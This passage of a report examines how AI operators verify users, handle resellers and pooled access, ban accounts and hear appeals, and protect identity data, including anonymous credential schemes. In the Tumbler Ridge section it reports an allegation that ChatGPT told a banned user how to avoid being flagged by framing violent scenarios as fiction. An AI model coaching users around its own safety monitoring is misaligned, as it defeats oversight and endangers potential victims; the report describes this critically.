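| Managed service | The firm's testers use Claude to examine a clinic's network | Receive finished work that staff have reviewed | Firms may apply |
| Constrained product | A scanner that finds and patches flaws in code | Use the product, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Firms may apply, for defensive work with data retention on |
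| Unconstrained product | A security assistant that the clinic's staff can chat with | Write prompts | Not yet available |

This distinction is sensible. In a managed service, everyone who types a prompt works for a firm that Anthropic has checked, so it doesn't matter much that Anthropic hasn't checked the clinic's staff. A chat assistant would give the firm's extra access to anyone with a login at any of its clients.

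The constrained product is harder to judge. A client can't ask a scanner to write an attack, but might upload code stolen from another company and get back a list of the code's weaknesses. The firm therefore has to check what its clients submit as well as who they are. Anthropic asks how customers will interact with the product and requires a named company officer to sign off. It aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its membership.

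An operator can sometimes offer access through another company's platform and still verify its riskiest users individually. A customer of a third-party platform built on Claude can ask the platform for an enrolment link, sign in to Anthropic's verification portal, link the platform account and apply for Defense Access or Red Team Access. The platform still carries the traffic, but Anthropic knows which account belongs to the approved customer.

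OpenAI is stricter about its own cyber programme. It says members may not resell access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. Firms that want to serve customers must use a separate partner programme, which OpenAI says works through "governed integrations and partner-operated workflows". Members can use the programme's models on Amazon Bedrock, but still need OpenAI's approval.

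Zero data retention brings further limits. OpenAI's April warning about cyber use it can't monitor applied especially to third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user, the setting and the purpose, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI now applies extra checks to each request from organisations with zero data retention, and can stop answering a suspicious one partway through. These checks are a reasonable substitute for reviewing past conversations, but they will miss an attack whose individual steps all look innocent.

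### Do buyers get the model they paid for?

People who buy from an unauthorised reseller often don't know who is selling. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 "shadow APIs". These services resell access through their own credentials, ignore regional restrictions and don't document where requests go. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Eleven used open-source software that makes it easy to share one set of accounts among many customers. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

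Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three popular services and tested whether each was what the seller claimed. Their main method identifies a model from the way it answers a fixed set of questions, and it was right 96% of the time on models they had set up themselves. Eleven of the 24 purchases failed the test. One model sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers that matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In four of the 11 failures, the answers matched a larger or newer model from the same company, so those buyers may have got something better than they ordered.

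Passing the identity test didn't guarantee good answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API but about 37% through all three resellers, even though the identity test matched the right model at each. The resellers might have changed its settings or instructions, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later study of current models, tested 20 relays (third-party services that forward requests) selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It used questions that the real model usually gets right and cheaper models usually get wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave results significantly different from the real model's for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, a cheap relay's "Opus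 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the real one answered all of them correctly.

The gap between cheap and full-price relays could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't choose the relays at random. The test also misses most partial swaps. When a simulated relay replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test flagged it only 4% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that a relay always uses the advertised model. A flag doesn't prove a swap either, because a relay can change the results by adding its own instructions. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag.

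Relays can also bill users incorrectly. Operators charge by the token, a fragment of text. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. The researchers could check account balances at six relays, and one of them had charged for the extra tokens. Four relays returned instructions to use software tools after the user had forbidden it. The researchers found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and setup requests.

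These studies matter to operators as well as buyers, because a reseller that sells Qwen under another model's name may never send the request to the operator whose model the customer paid for. Closing that reseller's accounts would then do little to stop its business, and a harmful answer that a customer attributes to Claude may have come from another model.

### The case for pooled access

The best reason to allow pooled access is that many people have good grounds to keep their names separate from their questions. Priya's employer might see her account, a court might demand the operator's records, or a thief might steal them. An operator that never learns who asked a question can't reveal that person's name. A contract requiring deletion adds some protection, but it is better for DuckDuckGo to remove the name before sending the request, because Priya then doesn't have to trust the operator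 to keep its promise.

But pooling can reveal one user's information to another. To save work, operators store the processed beginning of long prompts in a cache and reuse it when the same text arrives. If a relay sends all its customers' requests through one credential, those customers may share a cache. One customer can then submit a confidential document, see from the usage figures that part of it was already cached, and learn that someone else in the pool recently sent it.

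Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tested this using only accounts they controlled. Five open-source relay programs all allowed it when customers shared a credential, which was the default. On OpenRouter, they found it for 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. The user still has to know or guess most of the text, and doesn't learn who sent it. Relays can't solve the problem just by giving each customer a separate workspace with the operator, because Anthropic allows an organisation only 100 of them. Sun and colleagues estimate that costs would rise by 1.7% to 2.5% if an operator kept a separate cache for each labelled user and shared only public text between them.

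Pooled access can also be cheap. Duck.ai's free version includes GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and a marketplace lets users try a dozen companies' models without opening a dozen accounts. Some of the savings at unauthorised resellers are illusory, because some of the models they sell give wrong answers.

Some people can't pass an ID check, and others live in a country the operator doesn't serve. Zhang and colleagues found their 17 resellers in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where some models are hard to reach legally. Zhang and colleagues don't treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, which seems fair to a student with no official way to pay. An operator can hardly endorse resellers that evade its country rules, but it can support authorised services that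 accept people without documents. Anonymous credentials might eventually let such services prove a fact about a user without naming them.

Pooled access protects an abuser as much as it protects Priya. But a label from a well-run intermediary lets the operator count one user's requests and block that user about as well as an ordinary chatbot account does, since such an account often rests on an email address that anyone can create in a minute. The operator does lose clues such as the network address and payment card. Labelled pools seem reasonable for capabilities that an operator already offers to anyone with an email address. They are a poor way to offer help with attacking a power grid, because the operator needs to know who is asking and who gave permission.

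## Suspending accounts, linking repeat offenders and hearing appeals

An operator that finds a suspicious account can slow it down, block a risky capability, ask for ID, suspend the account, ban the person behind it or report them to the police. It can do most of this without knowing the user's name. Verified identity matters most when the user has a second account or could easily open one.

At OpenAI, software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff then read it in context. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), they can dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. In milder cases it can warn the user or limit their access, and it considers past violations, according to OpenAI's *Transparency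 & content moderation* (2026).

| Step | What the operator can do without a verified identity | What a verified identity adds |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the account | Delay answers or lower the quota | The limit can cover the person's other verified accounts |
| Restrict a capability | Block it on that account | The person can't regain it by applying from another account |
| Ask for ID | Ask for a phone code or payment card instead | The operator can see whether it has already banned this person |
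| Suspend | Stop the account while staff review it | After a theft, the real owner can prove the account is theirs |
| Ban | Close the account and any that share its card or device | The operator can recognise the person if they verify again |
| Report | Give the police the conversation, email address and payment details | The police get a checked name and date of birth |

The operator can skip steps. Someone who seems to be planning a bombing should not first get a lower quota.

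### ID as an alternative to a ban

Under the privacy policy that took effect on 8 July, some flagged Claude users can appeal by verifying their identity instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. This is unusual, because in an appeal a user normally argues that the decision was wrong and a reviewer looks again at what they did. A passport can help rebut an accusation only when the accusation is about identity, for example that the account is one of 500 run by the same reseller. It is no evidence of why someone asked how to write ransomware. Verification does make a second chance less risky for Anthropic, because a verified user who offends again will find it harder to return after a ban.

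Anthropic doesn't say what happens to a flagged user who refuses the identity check, but it presents the check as an alternative to suspension, so refusing probably leads to suspension. Users may be unable to send requests until they finish the check, according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, so ignoring the prompt could have much the same effect. OpenAI is more explicit about its age checks, stating in *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* that access may stay restricted until the user completes a required check.

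Refusing to verify identity is weak evidence of guilt. People who misuse a chatbot have a reason to refuse, but so do people who are hiding from a violent ex-partner or don't want to give Persona a face scan. An operator could offer users who refuse a human review of their flagged conversations instead. This would be a better test than a passport check in the ransomware case, but it wouldn't help much against a suspected reseller.

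### When verification ends in a ban

Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October some Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One was a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. Anthropic's published rules exclude certain countries and regions and don't mention citizenship. The company had not commented when Meduza published.

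The complaints don't show that the passports caused the bans. Anthropic may have asked these people for ID because it already suspected them of using Claude from Russia through a VPN. People who pass a check also have less reason to post about it, and some users reportedly passed with Russian driving licences or Chinese passports.

A user in Georgia posted a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of violations and that staff had confirmed them. The team didn't tell him which rule he had broken, so he couldn't know whether to send proof of where he lived or an explanation of something he had asked Claude.

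### Banning a person instead of an account

To ban a person rather than a single account, the operator has to block every account they have or later open. That requires knowing who held the first account, keeping enough of a record to recognise them, and checking new accounts against it. If a new account needs only an email address, the operator can't check it against a passport on file from the old one.

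Without ID, the operator has to link accounts using clues such as a shared payment card, which can point to the wrong person. If two brothers share a laptop and a bank card, a ban on one could easily close the other's account. If both have verified their identities, the operator can tell them apart.

In a company, a ban can affect many more people. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately* describes a firm that lost more than 60 Claude accounts and got them back after about 15 hours. Someone whose own account is in good standing can ask Anthropic to review a hold on their organisation, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. If the operator can trace a violation to one employee's named seat, it may not need to stop everyone else's work.

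### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of the suspect in a Canadian mass shooting about eight months before the attack but did not tell the police, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported. OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Software had detected the account in June 2025, and staff had reviewed it. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for contacting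 the police.

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed this one. The company found the account only after the police had named her, and then told the police about it, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine Mother Jones later reported that OpenAI had banned the first account over talk of attacking a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly told her how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. OpenAI didn't respond to requests for comment on the report.

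If OpenAI had required ID from every user, it could probably have linked the two accounts, unless she had used someone else's document. Checking ID only on flagged accounts would have been much less certain to work. OpenAI would have had to ask for her ID before closing the first account, then find a reason to ask again on the second. If the Mother Jones report is right, she was learning how to avoid being flagged.

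Even if OpenAI had linked her accounts perfectly, it might only have closed the second one, and she could then have moved to another company's chatbot. OpenAI's stated reason for not calling the police in June 2025 was that it saw too little danger, not that it didn't know who she was.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible in the preceding months, and that it would report the June 2025 account under the new criteria. A user no longer has to mention the target, method and timing of an attack before OpenAI contacts the police, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police, better detection of repeat violators, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which the software flags possible violence.

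The AI minister's office said that by September OpenAI was in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and had reviewed past cases, but that it would be "premature" to call these steps sufficient. Neither O'Leary's letter nor OpenAI's April account of its process explains how the company links accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it would catch a similar user today.

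British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, arguing that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had refused provincial officials' request to see the conversations, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents. An RCMP spokesman, however, said that every company had complied with police requests.

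### When to tell the police

An operator can report a threat without checking anyone's ID, and the police can ask the operator for whatever account details it holds. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for data other than conversations, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous six months, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. A verified name would mainly save the police time, which could matter a great deal if an attack is a day away. But if the owner had lent or sold the account, the police might go to the wrong house.

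Operators report child sexual abuse material much more often. In the same half-year, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes them to the police. These reports may contain information about the user responsible, and OpenAI may submit several about one person. Anthropic sent 15,079, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known material, which requires far less interpretation than assessing a conversation about violence.

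Chatbot companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026), so each operator largely chooses its own threshold for reporting users to the police. An ID check doesn't make that choice easier. Suppose 10,000 users a year write something alarming, and 10 of them would go on to attack someone. If the operator reports all 10,000, the police have a chance to stop every attack, but they may visit 9,990 harmless people. If it reports only the 500 most alarming users, and five of the attackers are among them, it spares 9,495 harmless people but misses the other five attackers.

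### How often appeals succeed

To appeal a ban by Anthropic, a user logs in to the banned account and fills out a form. Consumers can also delete the account and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. The table also uses figures from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025).

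| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

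The share of the latest bans that were wrong could be higher than the 0.37% reversed on appeal, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to fraud networks that opened new ones instead of appealing, but an honest person with a free account may not bother to appeal either. If 5% of the bans were mistaken, that would be 570,000 accounts, and the 42,000 reversals would have corrected only about 7% of them. The published figures are as consistent with that error rate as with one close to 0.4%.

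The share of successful appeals isn't a good measure of accuracy either, because Anthropic reviews its own decisions. A reviewer who sees the same signals as the software may repeat its mistake, especially if the user doesn't know what to rebut. The rise in successful appeals from 3.3% to 10.6% could mean Anthropic's bans got worse or its reviews got fairer.

Anthropic could learn much more by having independent reviewers re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen bans. If they found 50 mistakes, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. But the reviewers would need to see what the users had done, and other online platforms have been reluctant to allow this. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between platforms and their users, reported that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content it needed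 (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, so its reversal rate can't be compared with Anthropic's. EU law gives users the right to challenge platforms' decisions about their content and accounts. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. That figure covers removed posts as well as suspended accounts, so it isn't a fair benchmark for chatbots, but it shows that a company may reverse many of its decisions when users appeal.

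### Sharing bans between companies

A banned user can go to a competitor, which is the best argument for companies to warn each other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* notes that some offenders use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI publishes case studies to help others recognise such offenders, and Anthropic has shared technical evidence about distillation. Both companies described patterns of behaviour rather than circulating a list of names. Anthropic promises not to share identity data except with its fraud prevention partners or when a valid legal process requires it.

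A shared list of banned people would spread each company's mistakes to the others. Suppose 10 million honest people each use the same four chatbots, run by different companies, and each company wrongly bans one in 1,000 of them. If the mistakes are independent, almost nobody loses access to all four, but about 40,000 people would if every company automatically copied the others' bans. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat even without a list, since a poisons specialist's questions may trigger every company's classifier.

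The companies also ban people for different reasons. OpenAI has served Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes. If OpenAI copied all of Anthropic's bans, it would enforce a rule it has chosen not to adopt. Sharing only the most serious cases, such as credible plans for violence, would be safer, and a company that receives a warning should review the account instead of closing it automatically. If someone wins an appeal at the company that first banned them, the other companies should clear their name too.

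OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so a user excluded by one could also be excluded by the other, even without a formal list. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Persona may use verification data to improve its fraud prevention. If a mistake at one company caused Persona's software to flag a particular document or face, the same person might fail the check at the other. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the person would have trouble discovering it because each company would see only a failed check.

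## Protecting identity data and verifying without names

When Maria verified her identity for Claude, Persona received a picture of her driver's licence, the details printed on it and a selfie. Face-matching software can also turn a selfie into a face template, a set of numbers describing the face's geometry. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new texts, Anthropic's new privacy policy lists all of these, along with the result of the check, as "Verification Data". Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images.

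This arrangement protects the images from someone who breaks into Anthropic's storage. It protects them less from someone who takes over the login of an employee who reviews appeals, because Anthropic lets staff open the records on Persona's platform. OpenAI's customers have raised the same concern. In a forum post, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a developer pointed out that Persona's documentation describes a command for retrieving an ID check. The documentation shows that Persona's customers can retrieve these checks, but not how often OpenAI does so.

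### Why the ID and the chats are safer apart

A thief who stole Maria's licence and selfie could try to open a bank account in her name. Her chats might reveal that she is ill or planning to leave her job, but a thief who had only the chats would still have to work out who she is. A thief who had both could threaten to tell her employer what she wrote.

Suppose thieves steal the chats of 100,000 users, 2,000 of whom wrote something they would pay to hide. If the text alone identifies one in 20 of those people, the thieves can blackmail 100 of them. With a verified name for every account, they can blackmail all 2,000.

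Many accounts already have a name attached, because the user pays by card or has their name in their email address. For these users, an ID check adds a document number, a date of birth and a face template, and makes it harder to deny that the account is theirs. The check changes much more for someone who signed up for the free plan with a throwaway address.

An operator can also reconnect records it has separated. When Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the company detaches it from the user's ID before using it to train its safety software. But under its policy, the company can identify the user again to enforce its rules.

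### How long the companies keep the data

Anthropic is much more specific about how long it keeps chats than how long it keeps ID data. It requires Persona to delete verification data within limits Anthropic sets, but CyberInsider noted that Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention periods for documents, selfies or face templates. A spokesperson also didn't tell TechCrunch when the company deletes them, according to the Miami Herald.

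On its current help page for identity checks, OpenAI does not say how long data is kept. The best available figures come from emails by Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, which the security researcher celeste (2026) published in *the watchers, pt. 2*. Song wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI's limit was one year and that Persona let no customer keep data for more than three years.

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
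|---|---|---|
| ID and selfie from an identity check | No published period | One year, according to Song |
| ID or selfie from an age check | Yoti deletes it as soon as it has checked the age | Persona deletes it within 7 days |
| Consumer chats | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, with exceptions |
| Chats flagged for breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and safety scores for up to 7 | No specific period in its consumer FAQ |

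Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* sets out a five-year retention period, and Anthropic applies a 30-day period to people who don't allow training. A separate Anthropic page gives longer periods for flagged chats. OpenAI can keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already unlinked them from the account. For API customers, it normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

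The age checks show that a company can verify something and quickly delete the evidence. OpenAI lets users cover the ID number on a document before uploading it for an age check. Identity checks are harder to handle this way, because an operator that wants to recognise a banned person later has to keep something from the first check. It could keep a scrambled version of the document number instead of the picture, which would reveal a second attempt with the same passport but not an attempt with a new one.

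Deleting the image of a user's licence doesn't make the account anonymous again if the operator keeps a record of whose account it is. A useful retention policy would therefore cover the name and the verification result as well as the images.

### The Discord leak

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder seeking a ransom had compromised 5CA, a company that handled some of its customer support. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), the breach may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which 5CA had been using to review appeals about users' ages.

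SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. That is hard to reconcile with Discord's figure of 70,000 users, since it would mean about 29 photos per user. Discord had a reason to understate the number, and the hackers to exaggerate it.

The Discord breach also exposed some users' names, email addresses, IP addresses and messages to support staff. Some people's IDs could therefore be linked to things they had written, although Discord found no access to their ordinary messages on the platform.

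Anthropic's staff review appeals on Persona's platform, so they don't need a second copy of the ID in a support system. This should avoid one weakness in Discord's arrangement. But a frustrated user might still email a passport photo to the support team. Operators should tell users not to do this, and should delete any photo that arrives.

### What Persona exposed

In February 2026, celeste and two other researchers found readable copies of Persona's website code on a public server. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that there were nearly 2,500 files, including code for comparing faces with watchlists and for screening people against lists of politically exposed persons, such as senior officials.

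The researchers had found code, and neither they nor Persona reported finding any customer's ID there. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had left the files on a test server that held no customer data, and that Persona took the server offline 24 minutes after its security team learned of the researchers' post. Harris adds that anyone who visits the company's dashboard downloads the same code in a less readable form.

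The researchers also found a server address containing "openai-watchlistdb". Public certificate records show that the address had existed since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI announced its ID checks. Some people concluded that OpenAI was comparing users' faces with watchlists and that Persona was passing their data to the US government.

The evidence doesn't establish either claim. The code shows what Persona's software can do for all its customers combined, but not which features OpenAI switched on. Song told celeste that the server compared only names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions lists, stored nothing and contained no biometric code. He also denied that Persona sent OpenAI users' data to the US or Canadian agencies that track financial crime. celeste couldn't check these statements from outside, and Persona had not answered nine of the researchers' 18 questions.

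Song also disclosed that more than 99% of matches on Persona's watchlists were false, and that 20 entries caused over 40% of the false matches. If he is right, someone who shares a name with one of those 20 people will have trouble at many companies. Persona lets its customers clear such people by comparing faces, which reduces mistaken matches but requires more sensitive data.

Persona runs Claude's identity check, and users can't choose a different company. Some objected to Persona because the investment firm Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded, has backed both Persona and Anthropic, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Persona replied that Thiel has no role in its operations. Letting users choose a verifier would address this distrust better than a denial, though each extra verifier would be another place IDs could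 leak from.

### Faces, consent and court orders

People can change a leaked password but not their face. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, one of the strictest US laws on biometric data, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry, and to publish a schedule for deleting the scan. The company must delete it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for at least $1,000 if a company breaks these rules.

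Persona's terms, as quoted in the forum post, set the same three-year limit for face scans. celeste asked whether Persona had assessed its compliance with the Illinois law, but the question went unanswered.

EU law generally requires explicit consent, or another specific legal ground, before a company uses biometric data to identify someone. Anthropic's policy relies on consent when a user chooses to verify with biometric data. That consent isn't very free if users who refuse may lose their accounts. Anthropic could make the choice freer by offering a check without a face scan.

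On its help page, Anthropic promises to give identity data to the authorities only when a valid legal process requires it. But its privacy policy, which covers personal data in general, also lets it share data with the police or others if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with fraud or enforce its terms. Users can't easily tell which rule applies to their passport. The previous policy already allowed disclosure to protect people's health and safety, so the current wording is only partly new.

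A court can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI had to save new conversations until that September. An operator can't hand over a record it never collected, which is the main legal advantage of verifying people without learning their names.

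### People without documents, and questions people don't ask

The World Bank has estimated that around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many are children or live in places with little internet access, so the number who would use a frontier chatbot if it didn't require ID is much smaller. Other people have an ID that the operator won't accept, such as an expired passport, although OpenAI does accept residence and work permits.

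If 1% of the invented operator's 10 million users had no acceptable document, a universal check would exclude 100,000 people even if the software made no mistakes. Better cameras and more attempts wouldn't help them. An operator could let a school, charity or employer vouch for them, but would then have to watch for organisations that sell their approval.

Identity checks may also discourage people who could easily pass them. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read. After newspapers revealed the extent of US internet surveillance in June 2013, visits fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison.

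This is indirect evidence about ID checks, because Wikipedia didn't ask its readers for ID and the news was about government spying. The effect on chatbot use might be smaller, since most users already log in, or larger, since people tell chatbots more about themselves. An operator could find out by randomly assigning some new users to an ID check and comparing how often each group asks about subjects like addiction, debt or abuse. If verified users asked less often, the check would be doing harm even if no data leaked.

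### How an anonymous credential works

An operator can sometimes confirm a single fact about a user, such as being over a certain age, without receiving the user's full identity. Persona offers a service that does this, though Persona itself still sees the ID. With an anonymous credential, even the company that checked the ID can't recognise the credential when its holder uses it.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, sets out two requirements for these credentials. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services should be able to trace the holder's activity across services, even if they work together.

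Suppose Maria's state government is the issuer. She shows her ID once, and the state checks that she doesn't already have a credential. It then has to sign a number for her without seeing it, which it can do with a technique called a blind signature.

A toy version uses only the remainders left after dividing by 33. The state signs a number by raising it to the seventh power, a method it keeps secret. Anyone can check a signature by cubing it, which should give back the original number.

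Maria secretly picks 5 and hides it by multiplying it by 2³. This gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The state signs the 7 by raising it to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28. Maria divides by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 14. Anyone can check that 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so 14 is a valid signature on her number. The state has seen only 7 and 28. When 5 and 14 turn up later, it can't tell that they are Maria's, because a different disguise could have produced the same 7 from someone else's number. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the signing method by trial and error.

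The state could sign 1,000 such tokens for each person every month, and the operator could keep a list of the ones people have used. It is more convenient for Maria to hold one signed secret and derive a new number from it for each request. Her software computes the number from the secret, the month and a counter that runs from 1 to 1,000, then sends it with a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows the operator that the state signed her secret, that the counter is within the limit and that the number was computed correctly, without revealing anything else.

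To make a 1,001st request, Maria would have to reuse a counter, which would produce a number the operator has already seen. The operator would refuse the request and learn that somebody had gone over the limit, but not who.

In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force standardised Privacy Pass, a basic system for verifying users without names, which uses anonymous tokens for websites. A separate draft on rate-limited tokens splits the information between two organisations, so that one knows only the user and the other only the website. The first counts the user's token requests for each website, without seeing which website it is, and refuses more once the user reaches the limit. The two organisations could still identify the user's websites by pooling their records, so they have to be independent.

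### Prepaid requests without an account

*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) proposes a way to pay for AI services without logging in. A user deposits money in a blockchain contract and then makes requests. The service can check that each request has been paid for, but shouldn't be able to link the requests to the depositor or to one another.

The user proves with each request that enough money remains:

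(i + 1) × C_max ≤ D + R

Here i is the number of earlier requests, C_max is the most that one request can cost, D is the deposit and R is the total of past refunds. Suppose Maria deposits $100 and a request can cost at most 50 cents. Without refunds, she could make 200 requests. If each one actually costs 20 cents, she gets 30 cents back each time and can make 498 requests.

Spending the same credit twice has a harsher penalty than a refusal. For each request, the user's software computes

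y = k + a × x

where k is the user's secret key, a is a number tied to that particular credit, and x comes from the text of the request. The service receives x and y. One pair reveals nothing useful about k, but two pairs with the same a reveal it, because two points determine a straight line. If k is 7 and a is 3, a request with x = 2 gives y = 13. If the user spends the credit again on a request with x = 5, then y = 22. The service can now calculate that a is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3 and that k is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. With the key, it can take the user's deposit.

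Crapis and Buterin also propose a second deposit, which the service can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for example by asking for help building a weapon. The service can't keep the deposit, so it doesn't profit from false accusations. Each penalty appears on the blockchain, where outsiders can see how often the service imposes one. They may not be able to tell whether a penalty was justified, because the service doesn't have to publish its evidence.

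This limits spending per deposit but doesn't limit use per person. A distiller with enough money could make 1,000 deposits and look like 1,000 customers. To stop that, the contract would have to accept only one deposit per personhood credential.

### How users give themselves away

Even perfect cryptography wouldn't hide everything about a request. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that a service can also see how long each answer is and how fast the model produces it. With enough requests, the service could group those that probably came from one user. He suggested charging fixed prices for a few standard sizes of request and answer, which he estimated would raise costs by 20% to 40%.

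He also found a flaw in a later version of the protocol. With each request, users sent the encrypted balance that the service had signed after their previous one, so the service could link each request to the next. Crapis changed the specification to disguise the balance each time. It's encouraging that a reader caught the mistake, but the mistake shows how easily one detail can defeat the protocol's purpose.

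Another commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits* noted that the deposit is a public transaction, which an exchange's identity records may connect to a name. Maria may also reveal who she is in her prompts. One commenter considered this problem unsolvable for anyone who uses the service for long. Another replied that hiding who paid and hiding what they wrote are separate problems, and that solving one is still worthwhile.

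The reply is fair, but the objection is serious for chatbots. The credential protects Maria well if she asks a single question about a rash, but if she asks a coding agent to work on her company's software for two days, every request will contain pieces of the same program, and the service can easily link them.

### Which controls survive

An operator can keep a good deal of control without knowing users' names, especially if the credential gives each user a stable pseudonym. In the design by Adler and colleagues, Maria would have one pseudonym at Anthropic and an unrelated one at OpenAI. Each company could recognise her when she returned, but the two couldn't match their records.

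| Control | With a stable pseudonym at each operator | With unlinkable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Quota per person | Works | Works |
| Age limit | Works if the issuer certifies age | Works if the issuer certifies age |
| Access for a class, such as licensed doctors | Works if the class is large | Works if the class is large |
| Ban | Works until the person gets a new credential | Needs extra cryptography or a deposit |
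| Spotting an attack spread over several requests | Works | Mostly fails |
| Naming a suspect | Fails | Fails |
| Joining records across companies | Fails | Fails |

The killer in Tumbler Ridge had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. If every user had needed a credential with a stable pseudonym, and she had used her own, OpenAI could have connected the two accounts without knowing her name. But to know whom to report to the police, OpenAI would have needed another clue, such as an email address or something she had written.

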